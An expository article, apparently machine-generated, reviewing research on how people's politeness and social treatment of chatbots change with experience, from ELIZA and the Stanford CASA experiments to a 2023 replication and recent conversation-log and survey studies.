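# How people's social treatment of chatbots changes with experience

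## What it means to treat a chatbot socially

People often treat chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, in ways they normally reserve for other people. They greet them, thank them and sometimes swear at them, even though they know chatbots are software. Observers have described this behaviour since the 1960s. According to a common account, it is strong at first and fades as users learn how the chatbot behaves.

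A user types "Hi there" to a chatbot, then "could you find me a train to Leeds that gets in before nine?", and answers the resulting list with "great, thanks". But the list is for Sunday and the user travels on a Monday. When it is still wrong after two corrections, the user types "are you stupid? I said MONDAY". Between people, the greeting would acknowledge that somebody is there, "could you" would leave the other person room to refuse that a bare order would not, and "thanks" would acknowledge a small favour. The insult would lay blame, which presupposes that the other person could have listened and failed to. It is much less clear whether these words do any of this when the other party is a program, and the user may never have thought about it.

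A politeness marker is a word or phrase, such as "please" or "could you", that softens a request or shows courtesy. A phatic message is one whose only purpose is social contact, such as a greeting or a goodbye.

### Behaviour, belief and feeling

The exchange about the trains records behaviour. It contains social responses, meaning behaviour toward a machine that follows rules for dealing with people, whatever the user believes about the machine. Anthropomorphism is the belief that something that is not human has human traits, such as feelings or intentions, and researchers usually have to ask users about it. Closeness, the sense of attachment or intimacy that some users report, is distinct from both. A person can curse a printer without thinking it malicious, or be fond of a chatbot while having a realistic view of how it works.

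The three can also move in different directions. Friends drop formalities as they grow closer, so when a user stops writing "please" after a month, researchers can't tell from the log whether the user has come to see the chatbot as a mere tool or has become comfortable with it.

### ELIZA and its users

The oldest evidence comes from ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1960s and that many now call the first chatbot. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) points out that he wanted a platform for research into conversation between people and machines and did not intend to invent the chatbot.

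*ELIZA*, Weizenbaum's paper of January 1966, explained how the program worked. The user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and the program scanned it for keywords (the largest dictionary so far held about fifty) and picked the one with the highest rank. Each keyword came with templates for taking a sentence apart and rules for assembling a reply from the pieces. For "It seems that you hate me", one template looked for "you" followed later by "me" and extracted the words between them. A rule then put those words into a stock phrase, which gave "What makes you think I hate you". The program would have handled any other verb in the same way. The ranking made some replies look shrewd. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranked "I", because Weizenbaum thought that people who talk in universals usually have someone specific in mind. The program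 could therefore print "Who in particular are you thinking of". When it found no keyword, it printed a filler such as "Please go on" or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

The best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who largely reflects the patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a psychiatrist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. DOCTOR's users supplied the understanding in the same way. The rules also covered courtesies, such as answering "Hello" with "How do you do, please state your problem". There were four replies to "sorry", the last of which was "I've told you that apologies are not required", so Weizenbaum seems to have expected people to apologise to the program more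 than once.

A year later, Weizenbaum (1967) told the story that made ELIZA famous, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine", he wrote, but after a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. He told the story then as a tribute to how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding, but by 1976, in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he found it alarming. In a passage from the book quoted in *Weizenbaum's secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024), he wrote that users became "emotionally involved" with startling speed and "unequivocally" anthropomorphized the computer, and that very short exposures could bring on "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes another line from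 the same pages, in which Weizenbaum saw clear evidence that people were addressing the computer as a person, "in intimate terms".

Weizenbaum presented emotional involvement, anthropomorphism and intimate address as one discovery, but the first is a feeling, the second a belief and the third a kind of behaviour. His secretary is a poor example of that discovery. In both accounts she knew what the program was, and the only thing he saw her do was ask for privacy, which was a request to him rather than to the machine. ELIZA's sessions were printed on paper, and Nick Montfort, quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, compares the printed record to a diary. She could have wanted her employer out of the room for the same reason a person writing in a diary would, without thinking of the program as a person.

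Weizenbaum's instructions also encouraged intimate talk. Before a first session, users of DOCTOR were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and never step out of the role. Users who talked intimately under those instructions may only have been pretending. But the 1966 paper mentions some subjects who were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. Those subjects mistook the program for a person, which Weizenbaum's secretary, by his own account, did not.

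The historical record is also thin. Berry and Ciston found that later writers often treat the secretary and the "young lady" whose dialogue Weizenbaum printed as one person, and that he appears to have tidied the dialogue before publication. The user hopes to get along with her father in a version from March 1965, but with her mother in the published one. Berry and Ciston speculated that the women were composites, though they think it is clear that the secretary did use the program and now believe they know her name.

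Andrei Yershov, an eminent Soviet computer scientist, may be a better example of the gap between belief and behaviour. *The Promise of the Doctor Program* (McCorduck, 2020) describes his visit to Stanford in 1965, when he asked to see Doctor, a related program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby. Yershov understood what a program was. He typed that he was tired from travelling and being away from home. The program printed "Tell me about your family", and he confided intimate worries about his wife and children while McCorduck and others looked on. McCorduck leaves open whether he was playing, and it is hard to see how an onlooker could have told.

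### Weizenbaum's claim

Weizenbaum's 1966 paper opens with the maxim that to explain is to explain away. Once a program's inner workings are explained plainly enough, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and, in Weizenbaum's image, moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. He hoped his paper would do this to ELIZA. The idea also reached the general public. The *ELIZA manual*, for a home-computer version, warned buyers that the program might feel like "just a gimmick" once they knew its secrets, and advised them to play with it first.

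Weizenbaum claimed that a programmer's explanation of a program changes how intelligent an observer judges it to be. This is the earliest form of the recalibration account for chatbots, and it is narrower than the usual version. An observer could revise that judgement and still greet the program. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users' sense of intimacy persisted even after Weizenbaum had described how ELIZA worked and told them that it understood nothing. The article is a retelling decades later and gives no count of users, so it cannot refute Weizenbaum's claim, but it suggests that the claim holds for some responses and not for others.

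Later in the same paper, Weizenbaum also describes how a user's opinion of a conversational partner can change with use. People make generous assumptions about the partner and keep them as long as they can reconcile the replies with them. An odd reply may at first raise the user's opinion of the partner, because the user invents a clever reason for it. The user concludes that the partner is not so smart after all only when such excuses become "too massive and even self-contradictory". Weizenbaum had no measurements to support this, but he proposed experiments in which some subjects would be told they were talking to a machine and others would be allowed to believe in a human typist. The experimenters would then degrade the program's performance step by step to see when it lost credibility.

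### The account as a chain

Recalibration here means a change in how a user treats or perceives a chatbot after experience with it, in either direction. The common account, on which social treatment starts strong and fades, then comes apart into four steps:

1. Cues in the chatbot's output, such as the word "I" or a reply that takes up what the user has just typed, trigger social responses.
2. With use, the user meets patterns that a person would not produce, for instance the same stock phrase for the fifth time.
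3. The user's beliefs about the machine change.
4. The user's behaviour changes to match.

Each step can fail while the others hold. The cues are the best studied, because of the 1990s experiments known as CASA ("Computers Are Social Actors"). A user may notice non-human patterns and explain them away, as Weizenbaum described. A user may also have no mistaken belief to revise. If Yershov knew from the start that he was typing to a program, the account gives no reason why his behaviour should change with experience.

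Behaviour can also change without any change of belief. Suppose the traveller to Leeds discovers that "leeds monday before 9" brings up the same trains as a courteous sentence. He stops being courteous because it takes extra typing and doesn't change the result, but he may still believe what he did before about the nature of the machine. A fall in politeness therefore supports the full chain only if someone has also measured beliefs and found that they changed first.

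Experience can just as well make people treat a chatbot more socially. A person who expects something like a telephone menu and gets a sensible answer may start saying thank you. If half of a group becomes warmer toward a chatbot and half becomes cooler, a study that reports only the average may find no change, even though everyone in it has adjusted how they treat the chatbot.

Courtesy toward a machine need not rest on a mistaken belief about it, though the account tends to assume that it does and that experience corrects the mistake. Weizenbaum's 1967 paper includes a session with a later version of ELIZA that did arithmetic and did not play a therapist. The user teaches the program a few German phrases and then asks in German, with a "bitte" (please), for the square of a number. When the program fails to understand, the user apologises ("tut mir leid"), rephrases, gets the answer 900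 and types "Thank you". Weizenbaum does not name the typist, and since the session is a demonstration, some of the manners may have been for the reader's benefit. Still, a person who has just been feeding definitions into a program is hardly confused about what it is. Many people simply phrase requests with "could you", and "thanks" is a convenient way to mark a task as finished. Some users may also dislike being rude to anything. When people are polite for these reasons, experience has no mistaken belief to correct, and staying polite for years would not show that they still held one.

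### One conversation, one user, the whole population

"Fades with experience" can refer to three quite different stretches of time.

Researchers can study change within a single conversation by comparing early messages with late ones. Weizenbaum's image of crumbling describes this kind of change. But conversations between people also start with greetings and have thanks near the end, so a drop in phatic messages after the opening line is not evidence about how people treat machines. A fair test compares messages that serve the same purpose, such as a request before a breakdown and another after it.

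A within-user change is a difference between the same person's earlier and later conversations, perhaps weeks apart. The common account is about this span, one user's history, because only individuals learn. It is also the hardest span to study. Researchers have to link a person's sessions over time, and users who tire of a chatbot leave, so the later weeks over-represent those who liked it. Early sessions may also be unusual because of a novelty effect, in which users respond strongly to a technology that is new to them and less strongly as it becomes familiar. The ELIZA stories provide almost no evidence about this span. Weizenbaum himself stressed how short the exposures were, and neither the secretary's story nor Yershov's follows a user over many sessions.

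The average behavior of all users can change over the years because different people join or leave, even if no individual changes. This is called a composition effect, and it can look like learning. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 1,000 users who each write "please" in 60% of their conversations. A year later, another 1,000 people have joined who each write it in 20% of theirs. If everyone uses the chatbot equally often, the average has fallen from 60% to 40%, though no one has become less polite. A composition effect can also hide a real decline if polite newcomers join while existing users become curt.

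A result for one time span cannot be assumed to hold for the others. For example, a user might turn brusque by the tenth message of every conversation but still open each new one with "hi" after years of use.

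## Why people respond socially to computers at all

The claim that cues in a machine's output trigger social responses rests largely on the CASA experiments, which Clifford Nass and his colleagues ran at Stanford University in the 1990s. They argued that people apply social rules to computers that show social cues, even though they know a computer is not a person. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996), which drew on thirty-five studies, extended the claim to television and other media and summed it up as "media equal real life". Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber had published the prototype for these studies in 1994, an experiment on whether people are polite to a computer.

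### The politeness experiment

The experimenters borrowed a rule of manners from conversations between people, who tend to judge someone's performance more kindly when that person is the one asking. Reeves and Nass illustrate it with Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask people "How am I doing?" Most people will tell Koch he is doing fine, but the same people are likely to be franker if a newspaper's pollster phones that evening and asks about him. The answers Koch gets will also vary less than the pollster's, since nearly everyone tells him something pleasant. If the rule extends to computers, a computer that asks about its own performance should get higher and less varied ratings than it gets when something else does the asking.

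Each participant sat alone at a black NeXT computer that displayed plain text and buttons, with no voice, face or icon. It presented twenty facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each fact, the participant clicked to show how much they already knew about it. The program supposedly used these answers to choose further facts, but everyone got the same facts in the same order. The computer then set a test, marked it and praised its own teaching. Afterwards, participants rated how well adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "fair" described the session. Half entered their ratings on the same computer and half on a different one across the room.

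Participants who answered on the tutoring computer gave it higher ratings on twenty of the twenty-two adjectives than those who answered on another machine, and their answers varied less. Both groups had the same lesson, and the only planned difference was which machine asked the questions, so the quality of the teaching cannot explain the gap, even though nobody can tell whether any single rating was polite or honest. Between people, politeness produces this kind of gap, and because the computer had praised itself, a favorable rating was clearly the polite answer.

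The team then replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire. People who filled it in again gave less favourable and more varied answers than people who answered on the tutoring computer. The gap was about the same size when the computers spoke instead of displaying text. Reeves and Nass concluded that people need only a very slight cue to respond socially.

Two findings suggest that people can respond to the computer itself, rather than just being polite to its programmer. Participants who had used two computers all assumed that the same person had programmed both, so politeness to that person should have raised the ratings on both machines. *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* (Sundar and Nass, 2000) gave everyone an identical session, but told some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two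 groups responded differently, which shouldn't happen if people always have the programmer in mind.

A more mundane explanation, memory, is harder to rule out. Participants who stay at the same screen may better remember the computer's praise of itself. Moving to another computer or to paper removes both that reminder and any reason to be polite, so neither comparison can separate the effect of memory from that of politeness.

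The experiment also had no human tutor for comparison. The team generally took a finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer and ran the study again. This method can show that a social rule carries over to machines, but not that people follow it as strongly as they would with a person, which "media equal real life" seems to imply. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) made that comparison for interviews and found that participants worked harder to make a good impression on an interviewer they took to be human than on a computer.

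### From anthropomorphism to mindlessness

Nass at first described his results as evidence that even people who know computers well "exhibit anthropomorphism" (*Computers Are Social Actors*, talk at Stanford, 1992). Participants' comments made that interpretation hard to maintain. When the researchers explained the politeness prediction to them afterwards, every one of them replied confidently that they had not changed their ratings to be polite to a computer and never would. The team had deliberately chosen people who used computers daily, many of whom also wrote programs, so these participants were unlikely to think the machine had feelings.

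Nass and Moon (2000) proposed in *Machines and Mindlessness* that people respond socially to computers out of mindlessness, and they rejected anthropomorphism and deliberate social behaviour as explanations. Mindlessness, a term from the psychologist Ellen Langer, here means applying a social rule out of habit without considering whether it fits a machine. For example, when a program takes turns and comments on the user's answers, the user follows a familiar conversational routine and is polite to it.

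Whether such routines fade depends largely on where they come from. Reeves and Nass attributed them to "old brains". They argued that for nearly all of the 200,000 years humans have existed, anything that behaved socially was a person, so treating it as one became automatic. Nass and Moon instead called politeness and reciprocity "overlearned", meaning practised so often that people do them without thinking. A few months with a chatbot would not remove an evolved reflex. An overlearned habit is also hard to break, but a person can learn a competing one.

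The denials are weaker evidence than they look. A person who has just been told that they flattered a computer has an obvious reason to deny it, and participants were describing their thoughts afterward. Reeves and Nass are also not quite consistent, since they argue that people cannot report their social responses to media but rely on participants' reports to dismiss the idea that participants were playing make-believe.

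A more informative approach is to interfere with people's attention, as Eun-Ju Lee did in 2010 with a computer that flattered its users. They liked it better than a computer that made neutral comments, but they also became suspicious of what it told them. The suspicion disappeared when they had to do a second task at the same time. This fits the view in *The Media Equation* that people can treat a machine as a mere tool, but that doing so takes effort and they tend to stop when they are tired or busy. It gives less support to the idea that the social response itself depends on inattention, because people without a second task also liked the flattering computer better.

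Reeves and Nass also concluded that knowledge does not eliminate social responses to computers, because they had found these responses in "every group we have tested", including children and technology experts. But they were comparing different people, most of whom they saw once. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* that CASA experiments typically consisted of a single interaction with a computer that followed fixed rules. These experiments showed that years of using computers did not stop people from being polite to an unfamiliar tutoring program, but they did not test whether the same people's ratings of that program changed over many lessons.

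### The replication

If the response is automatic and experience doesn't affect it, the experiment should work as well now as it did then. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested this at Radboud University in the Netherlands, in what she describes as the first direct replication. She followed the procedure and scripts in *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), the journal report on the politeness studies. The book describes the original experiment as having twenty-two people in two groups, while Heyselaar describes thirty Stanford undergraduates in three groups of ten, one of which answered on paper.

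She recruited 132 people with an average age of 22.7, about three-quarters of them women, and gave them five euros or course credit. She had calculated that 128 would give her an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. As in the original, participants were given twenty facts about American culture, took a twelve-question test, and were all told they had got the same eight answers right. The computer gave itself credit for the correct answers. It called itself "this computer", never "I", and used no language that suggested a self or emotions.

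Seventy-four participants then answered the questionnaire on the same computer and fifty-eight on an identical one in the next room. They rated the tutoring on twelve adjectives and the scoring on nine, each from 1 to 9, and Heyselaar combined the twenty-one ratings into one score. To measure how much people within a group disagreed, she calculated the standard deviation of the ratings for each adjective and averaged the results. She left out the paper questionnaire because people may answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness.

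| | Original study | Heyselaar |
|---|---|---|
| Participants compared | 20 | 132 |
| Average rating, same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating, different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Test of the difference | t(17) = 3.5, p < 0.001 | t(130) = −0.2, p = 0.852 |
| Reported effect size | omega-squared = 0.36 | Cohen's d = −0.03 |
| Average spread, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Average spread, different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |
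| Test of the difference in spread | t(20) = 3.3, p < 0.001 | t(40) = 0.6, p = 0.533 |

The replication found neither sign of politeness. Cohen's d measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The original result, with ten people in each group, gives a d of about 1.6, while the replication's results are compatible with values from roughly −0.4 to 0.3. This rules out an effect of the original size, but people may still be very slightly polite to computers.

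Heyselaar concluded that CASA may hold only for "emergent" technology, meaning technology people have had little exposure to. The original participants used computers every day, but mostly for e-mail and word processing, so a computer that behaved at all socially was new to them. On this view, the politeness was a novelty effect that wore off across society. She adds that in a generation, people may no longer treat chatbots as social actors either.

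### Does the null result show that novelty wore off?

To support her reading, Heyselaar sorted earlier studies by how new their technology was. Researchers had found social responses to a talking car-navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text-based chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. The pattern is suggestive, but she sorted the studies after their results were known and had no measure of novelty. Her sorting treats robots as new in 2016 but familiar in 2021. Her list of successes also includes a 2018 study of politeness to smartphones, which were hardly new by then. Conversely, Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, reported that people were not polite to small computers, though such devices were fairly new then.

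One study she lists as finding no CASA effect fits the novelty account even less well. Daniel Johnson, John Gardner and Janet Wiles reported in 2004 that flattery from a computer worked on experienced computer users but not on inexperienced ones. If novelty were the cause, the result should have been the reverse.

The original effect may have been smaller than it seemed. With ten people in each group, a difference has to be almost a full standard deviation to be statistically significant, so a small real effect would reach significance only in samples where chance had exaggerated it. The Stanford team found the gap again with paper questionnaires and with voices, so it was probably more than a fluke, but those repetitions came from the same laboratory. If people in the 1990s were only slightly polite to computers, their behavior need not have changed much since.

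Heyselaar herself suggests another possibility. People now assume that devices share data through the internet, so her participants may have thought the first computer would have access to what they typed into the second, and been polite in both rooms. Her averages fit this surprisingly well. If people had stopped being polite, one might expect both groups' ratings to be near the 4.5 given by the original study's frank group, but both averaged 5.7, close to the polite group's 5.6. The spread of answers was also nearer to the polite group's. This is only a hint, because the Dutch students in 2022 may have used the rating scale differently from the Stanford students thirty years earlier, or liked the lesson more. The paper questionnaire that Heyselaar dropped would have helped to settle the question, because people wouldn't expect the computer to receive answers written on paper.

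The comparison also can't show how any one person changed, because no participant was in both samples. The samples came from different countries and generations. Students who grew up with talking software may never have been polite to a plain tutoring program, in which case experience didn't make them less polite to it.

The experiment is a good test of the strongest version of CASA. Reeves and Nass had claimed that a bare text display is enough to set off social responses in everyone, and this tutor had no name or face and never used the word "I". The result contradicted their claim. A chatbot built on a language model is very different, though, because it responds to what the user has just typed, asks about details and apologises for mistakes. The desktop tutor was both old-fashioned and poor in social cues, so the experiment cannot show which of these kept people from being polite to it.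 Another experiment could separate the two by giving newcomers and long-term users the same chatbot, in one version with many social cues and in another with few.

Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, think the cues are responsible. They think people now need stronger cues before they respond socially, so a plain text box no longer gets a social response, but a machine with more of a personal identity still does. Borges had built an AI agent called Liv, with its own phone number and avatar, and added it to group chats with his friends. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby. The evidence is two months of his own observations and twelve interviews, with no comparison group. The idea of a rising threshold can also explain almost any result, since weak cues can always be blamed when people don't respond socially. To test it, researchers would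 have to state beforehand which cues will be enough.

### Learned routines and reasons to anthropomorphize

The mindlessness explanation assumes that people have only one set of social habits, the one they use with each other. Andrew Gambino, Jesse Fox and Rabindra Ratan questioned this in 2020. They argued that people now deal with conversational machines often and for long stretches, and can develop human-machine scripts, which are learned routines for these interactions. As Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) summarise in *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, these routines may over time replace the ones people brought from human conversation.

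A user who follows such a script isn't necessarily thinking harder about what the machine is, because the new routine can become as automatic as the old one. A long-term user may type "trains leeds monday" with no more thought than a beginner gives to typing "hello". The script can also include some politeness, with users routinely typing "thanks" but no longer asking "how are you?". The theory therefore predicts that users will settle into regular habits specific to machines, but not that they will become less polite overall. This makes the theory plausible, but also rather hard to refute until someone specifies what the script contains.

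In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory to explain anthropomorphism, the belief Nass and Moon had ruled out as a cause of social responses to computers. According to the theory, people are more likely to attribute human traits to something when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply to it, when they want to understand and predict what it will do, and when they lack connection with other people.

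Experience should affect these factors differently. Someone who has used a chatbot for months can rely more on what they know about it and less on what they know about people, and they have less left to explain once its behavior becomes predictable. Both changes should reduce anthropomorphism, although an update that made the chatbot behave oddly could raise it again. But learning how a chatbot works doesn't relieve loneliness, so a lonely user may continue to see human traits in it long after a more sociable user has stopped. The theory also concerns what people believe, so using it to predict what they type requires a further assumption.

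The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when an experienced user meets an unfamiliar chatbot. If social responses are mindless and people can draw only on habits from dealing with other people, the user should respond to the chatbot's cues much as a beginner does. If social responses are a novelty effect, the user should become warmer again for a while, provided the new chatbot really seems new. A user with an established script for dealing with machines should apply it from the first message. On the three-factor theory, the response would depend heavily on how predictable the chatbot is and how lonely the user is. Counting how often people write "please" over a year would not separate these accounts, because several of them are consistent with a decline.

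### Claims of support from the age of language models

Researchers still treat CASA as established. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on language-model agents, starts its discussion of politeness from it. The survey also presents a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues as fitting the paradigm. They found that rude prompts tend to make language models perform worse in English, Chinese and Japanese. But that study measured how models respond to people's manners, not how people respond to machines, which is the subject of CASA. A model could have learned a link between rudeness and poor cooperation from its training text whether or not its users behave socially toward it.

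Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, state that CASA's core assumption "remains valid", with a possible exception for desktop computers, and cite *CASA in Action* (Xue and colleagues, 2026). According to OwnYourAI's summary, that study examined AI agents for fitness training at home. It combined text mining with surveys to relate features such as interactivity, humanness and sociability to users' trust, and trust to how actively they took part. The study shows how CASA's ideas can be applied, but it can't replace the politeness experiment as evidence, because people may trust a sociable fitness coach for being pleasant to use, without applying to it any rule they reserve for people.

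Li and colleagues similarly write that their survey "validates" CASA for socially anxious Chinese students. In questionnaires from 501 students, the more anxious students rated AI as more intelligent, and those who rated it as more intelligent tended to trust it more. The survey did not measure how the students behaved toward a chatbot. Even without CASA, one would expect people to trust a tool that seems intelligent.

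Dregger and colleagues studied how people perceive chatbots in three experiments with 395 participants in all, using one mock-up and two live systems built on language models. If people perceived chatbots as they perceive each other, a human personality test should describe both. Some human traits, such as agreeableness, did appear as distinct traits in chatbots. Extraversion did not, and participants particularly rejected the idea of an assertive chatbot. In the third experiment, answers to a standard human personality questionnaire were so inconsistent that only one of its five scales reached the minimum acceptable reliability. "Machine-likeness" and "monotony", however, worked as traits. Participants were describing something partly like a person and partly not, which fits the idea of separate routines for machines better than the idea that media equal real life. But these ratings concern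 perception, and people can behave politely toward something they perceive as monotonous.

Kleinert and colleagues (2026) report in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* that AI had this advantage only when it was labeled as human. Cues in the text evidently had a large effect, but people's beliefs about their partner also mattered. If people were responding purely mindlessly, those beliefs would make no difference.

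None of these 2026 studies replaces the tutor with a language model and tests whether ratings depend on who asks for them. A second computer running the same chatbot no longer clearly counts as a different party, so experimenters would have to ask one group to rate the chatbot within the same conversation, another to give its ratings to a chatbot with a different name and maker, and a third to fill in a paper form. Repeating this with the same people every few weeks would also show whether people stay polite to a machine they have come to know, which the Stanford experiments did not address.

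## Greetings, please and thank you

The Stanford experimenters had to infer politeness from ratings. Chatbot users type their courtesies, so researchers can either ask people how polite they are to AI or read what they type, and the two methods give very different results. Moore (2026) gave the self-reported figure in the title, *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*, and added that some Britons also apologise. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and classed only 5.6% as polite and 81.5% as blunt.

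Those conversations took place on the Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis on its own system to protect users' privacy, and the researchers, who are at Stanford, received only totals. A language model read each conversation and chose one of five labels for the user's tone:

| Label | What the definition covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | Dismissive, condescending, hostile or demeaning language | 0.9% |
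| Blunt | Terse commands or bare requests, with no softening and no acknowledgement of the answers | 81.5% |
| Neutral | A matter-of-fact tone without the usual politeness markers | 11.6% |
| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedging or appreciation | 5.6% |
| Deferential | Excessive politeness or apology that puts the user below the AI | 0.4% |

The label "blunt" sounds harsher than it is, since it covers bare requests such as "What is the boiling point of ethanol?", which hardly anyone would call bad manners. Blunt and neutral messages are also both defined as lacking politeness markers, so the split between them may be fairly arbitrary. It is safer to say that 94% of the conversations fell outside the two courteous categories.

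Even that figure depends on giving each conversation a single label. Shao and colleagues print an example from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The user opens with "Hey there!" and asks whether the chatbot wants to help, but soon orders it not to be vague and to write as much as possible. No single label describes that user well. Someone who sends ten bare instructions and then one "thanks" would probably count as blunt too.

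To check the model's labels, the researchers labelled only ten WildChat conversations by hand for each classification. The model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they rewrote its instructions until all the labels matched. If polite conversations were as rare in WildChat as in the final results, a random sample of ten would more likely than not contain none, so the check may never have tested whether the model labels politeness correctly.

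### Why the two figures differ

Part of the gap arises because the survey counts people and the Stanford study counts conversations. Suppose 70% of users are polite in one conversation out of twelve and the rest never are. If everyone has the same number of conversations, just under 6% of conversations will be polite, even if all users report their behavior accurately.

This works only if polite people are polite occasionally, and many say they are polite more often than that. Talker Research polled 2,000 American office workers who use AI, and 86% said they used "please" and "thank you" with it, with 27% saying they did so every time. For that 27% to account for only 6% of conversations, everyone else would need to have nearly six times as many conversations each. This is barely possible, because logs over-represent heavy users. But in a survey of 518 Britons and 510 Americans (sample sizes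 from Novyny.LIVE's *Afraid of a machine uprising*), TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports that 71% of British AI users said they were always polite, which would require everyone else to have almost forty times as many conversations each. Claude's users may be unusually curt, but it seems likelier that many respondents overstated how polite they are, or that one "please" was often not enough for a conversation to count as polite.

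The wording of the question also matters a lot. In Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, a July 2025 survey of 2,189 British adults, 67% of those who used AI said they were polite to it "always" or "sometimes". That summer, YouGov asked more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries whether they regularly said "please" or "thank you", and only 43% said yes, according to KnowTechie. The lowest figure comes from a poll of 1,500 British adults by Moonpig, a greeting card seller. In it, 23% said they thanked AI tools, slightly fewer than the 27% who thanked their satnav, according to IT Brief UK's *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues* (2026). But the 23% is a share of all adults, including those who don't use AI, and it excludes people who say "please" but never "thank you". YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* put weekly users at half of the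 population, so Moonpig's 23% could amount to as much as 46% of weekly users.

People also like to think of themselves as polite. Someone who typed "thanks so much" last night may remember that and forget the twenty bare follow-up questions before it. A pollster could measure the exaggeration by asking respondents to share their conversations and comparing the conversations with their poll answers.

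Finally, survey respondents may have had other products and tasks in mind. The Claude study covered only the website's chatbot, which many people use for work. People who talk to an assistant aloud may be more courteous than people who type. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues with 25 university students, described in *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), spoken conversations with ChatGPT contained more politeness markers than typed ones.

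Typed conversations in other settings can be much more polite than those in the Claude study. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) analysed 30 text conversations in which British and American participants followed a recipe with the help of an assistant. In this "Wizard-of-Oz" experiment, a person behind the scenes played the machine. Sixteen participants were what the researchers call hyper-efficient, moving through the recipe with messages like "next". Six asked a lot of questions and occasionally thanked the assistant. Seven were regularly polite and one was hyper-polite, so about a quarter were clearly courteous. The sample is small, though, and people may be more polite when they know that researchers will read their messages.

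The hyper-polite participant thanked and praised the assistant and even apologised for a question, but never typed "please". A study that counted only that word would have ranked this person among the least polite. Elsweiler and colleagues note that "please" is routine in British English, while Americans often avoid it, especially when one person has power over the other.

### Courtesy from the first message to the last

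Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) concluded in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* that people may treat a chatbot more socially as a conversation goes on, which is the opposite of the common account.

The researchers used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations that about 210,000 people had with various language models on a free website between April and August 2023. Most of the models were small, and all were far weaker than today's, so the study describes how people wrote to early chatbots. The researchers kept the 777,000 conversations in English, then removed those that a script had probably started. These were conversations whose first message appeared more than three times or shared its first or last 25 characters with another. This left 295,000 conversations. For each of the user's first ten messages, they counted words such as "please", "thanks" and "sorry" and divided the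 count by the message's length.

Users wrote "please" much more often in their second message than in their first. Its use then fell significantly and changed little afterwards. Users thanked the chatbot more often in the second message than in the first, and more often again by the fourth, after which the rate levelled off. Thanks typically came in the user's last message. Users also wrote "you" and "your" more often from the second message on, and their messages became shorter and simpler.

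Schneider and colleagues point out that people talking to each other usually say "please" with the first request. They suggest that chatbot users write their first message with a machine in mind, much as they would for a search engine, and start writing as they would to a person once they get a reply that reads as if a person had written it. They call this a conjecture that laboratory studies would have to confirm.

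The rise has several simpler explanations. The first is how "please" was counted. The rate is the number of uses divided by message length, so a single "please" raises it more in a short message. One "please" gives a rate of 1.7% in a first message of 60 words and 6.7% in a follow-up of 15 words, though the user has been equally polite both times. Follow-ups were shorter, so some of the rise must come from this. The share of messages with at least one "please" would have been a better measure, although it would favor long messages, which have more room for the word.

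The rise may also be a composition effect. Many conversations end after one exchange, so the average for second messages covers only the users who carried on. If polite people carry on more often, that alone would make "please" more frequent. Schneider and colleagues noticed a similar pattern when they studied toxic language, as many users who asked for toxic content gave up when the model refused. Their statistical test treats first and second messages as if they came from unrelated groups of people, so it can't detect the problem. Comparing the first and second messages within each conversation that has, say, five or more user messages would avoid it.

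The filter against scripts probably distorted the first messages too, making them look less social than they were. It counted a first message as automated if it appeared more than three times, and thousands of people must have opened with "hi" or "hello". "Hello, how are you today?" is exactly 25 characters long, so two people who began that way would have looked like one script. The filter also removed plenty of formulaic openings that weren't polite, so its effect on "please" is hard to guess. But it must have removed most of the conversations that began with a bare greeting, which are the clearest cases of people treating the chatbot socially from the start.

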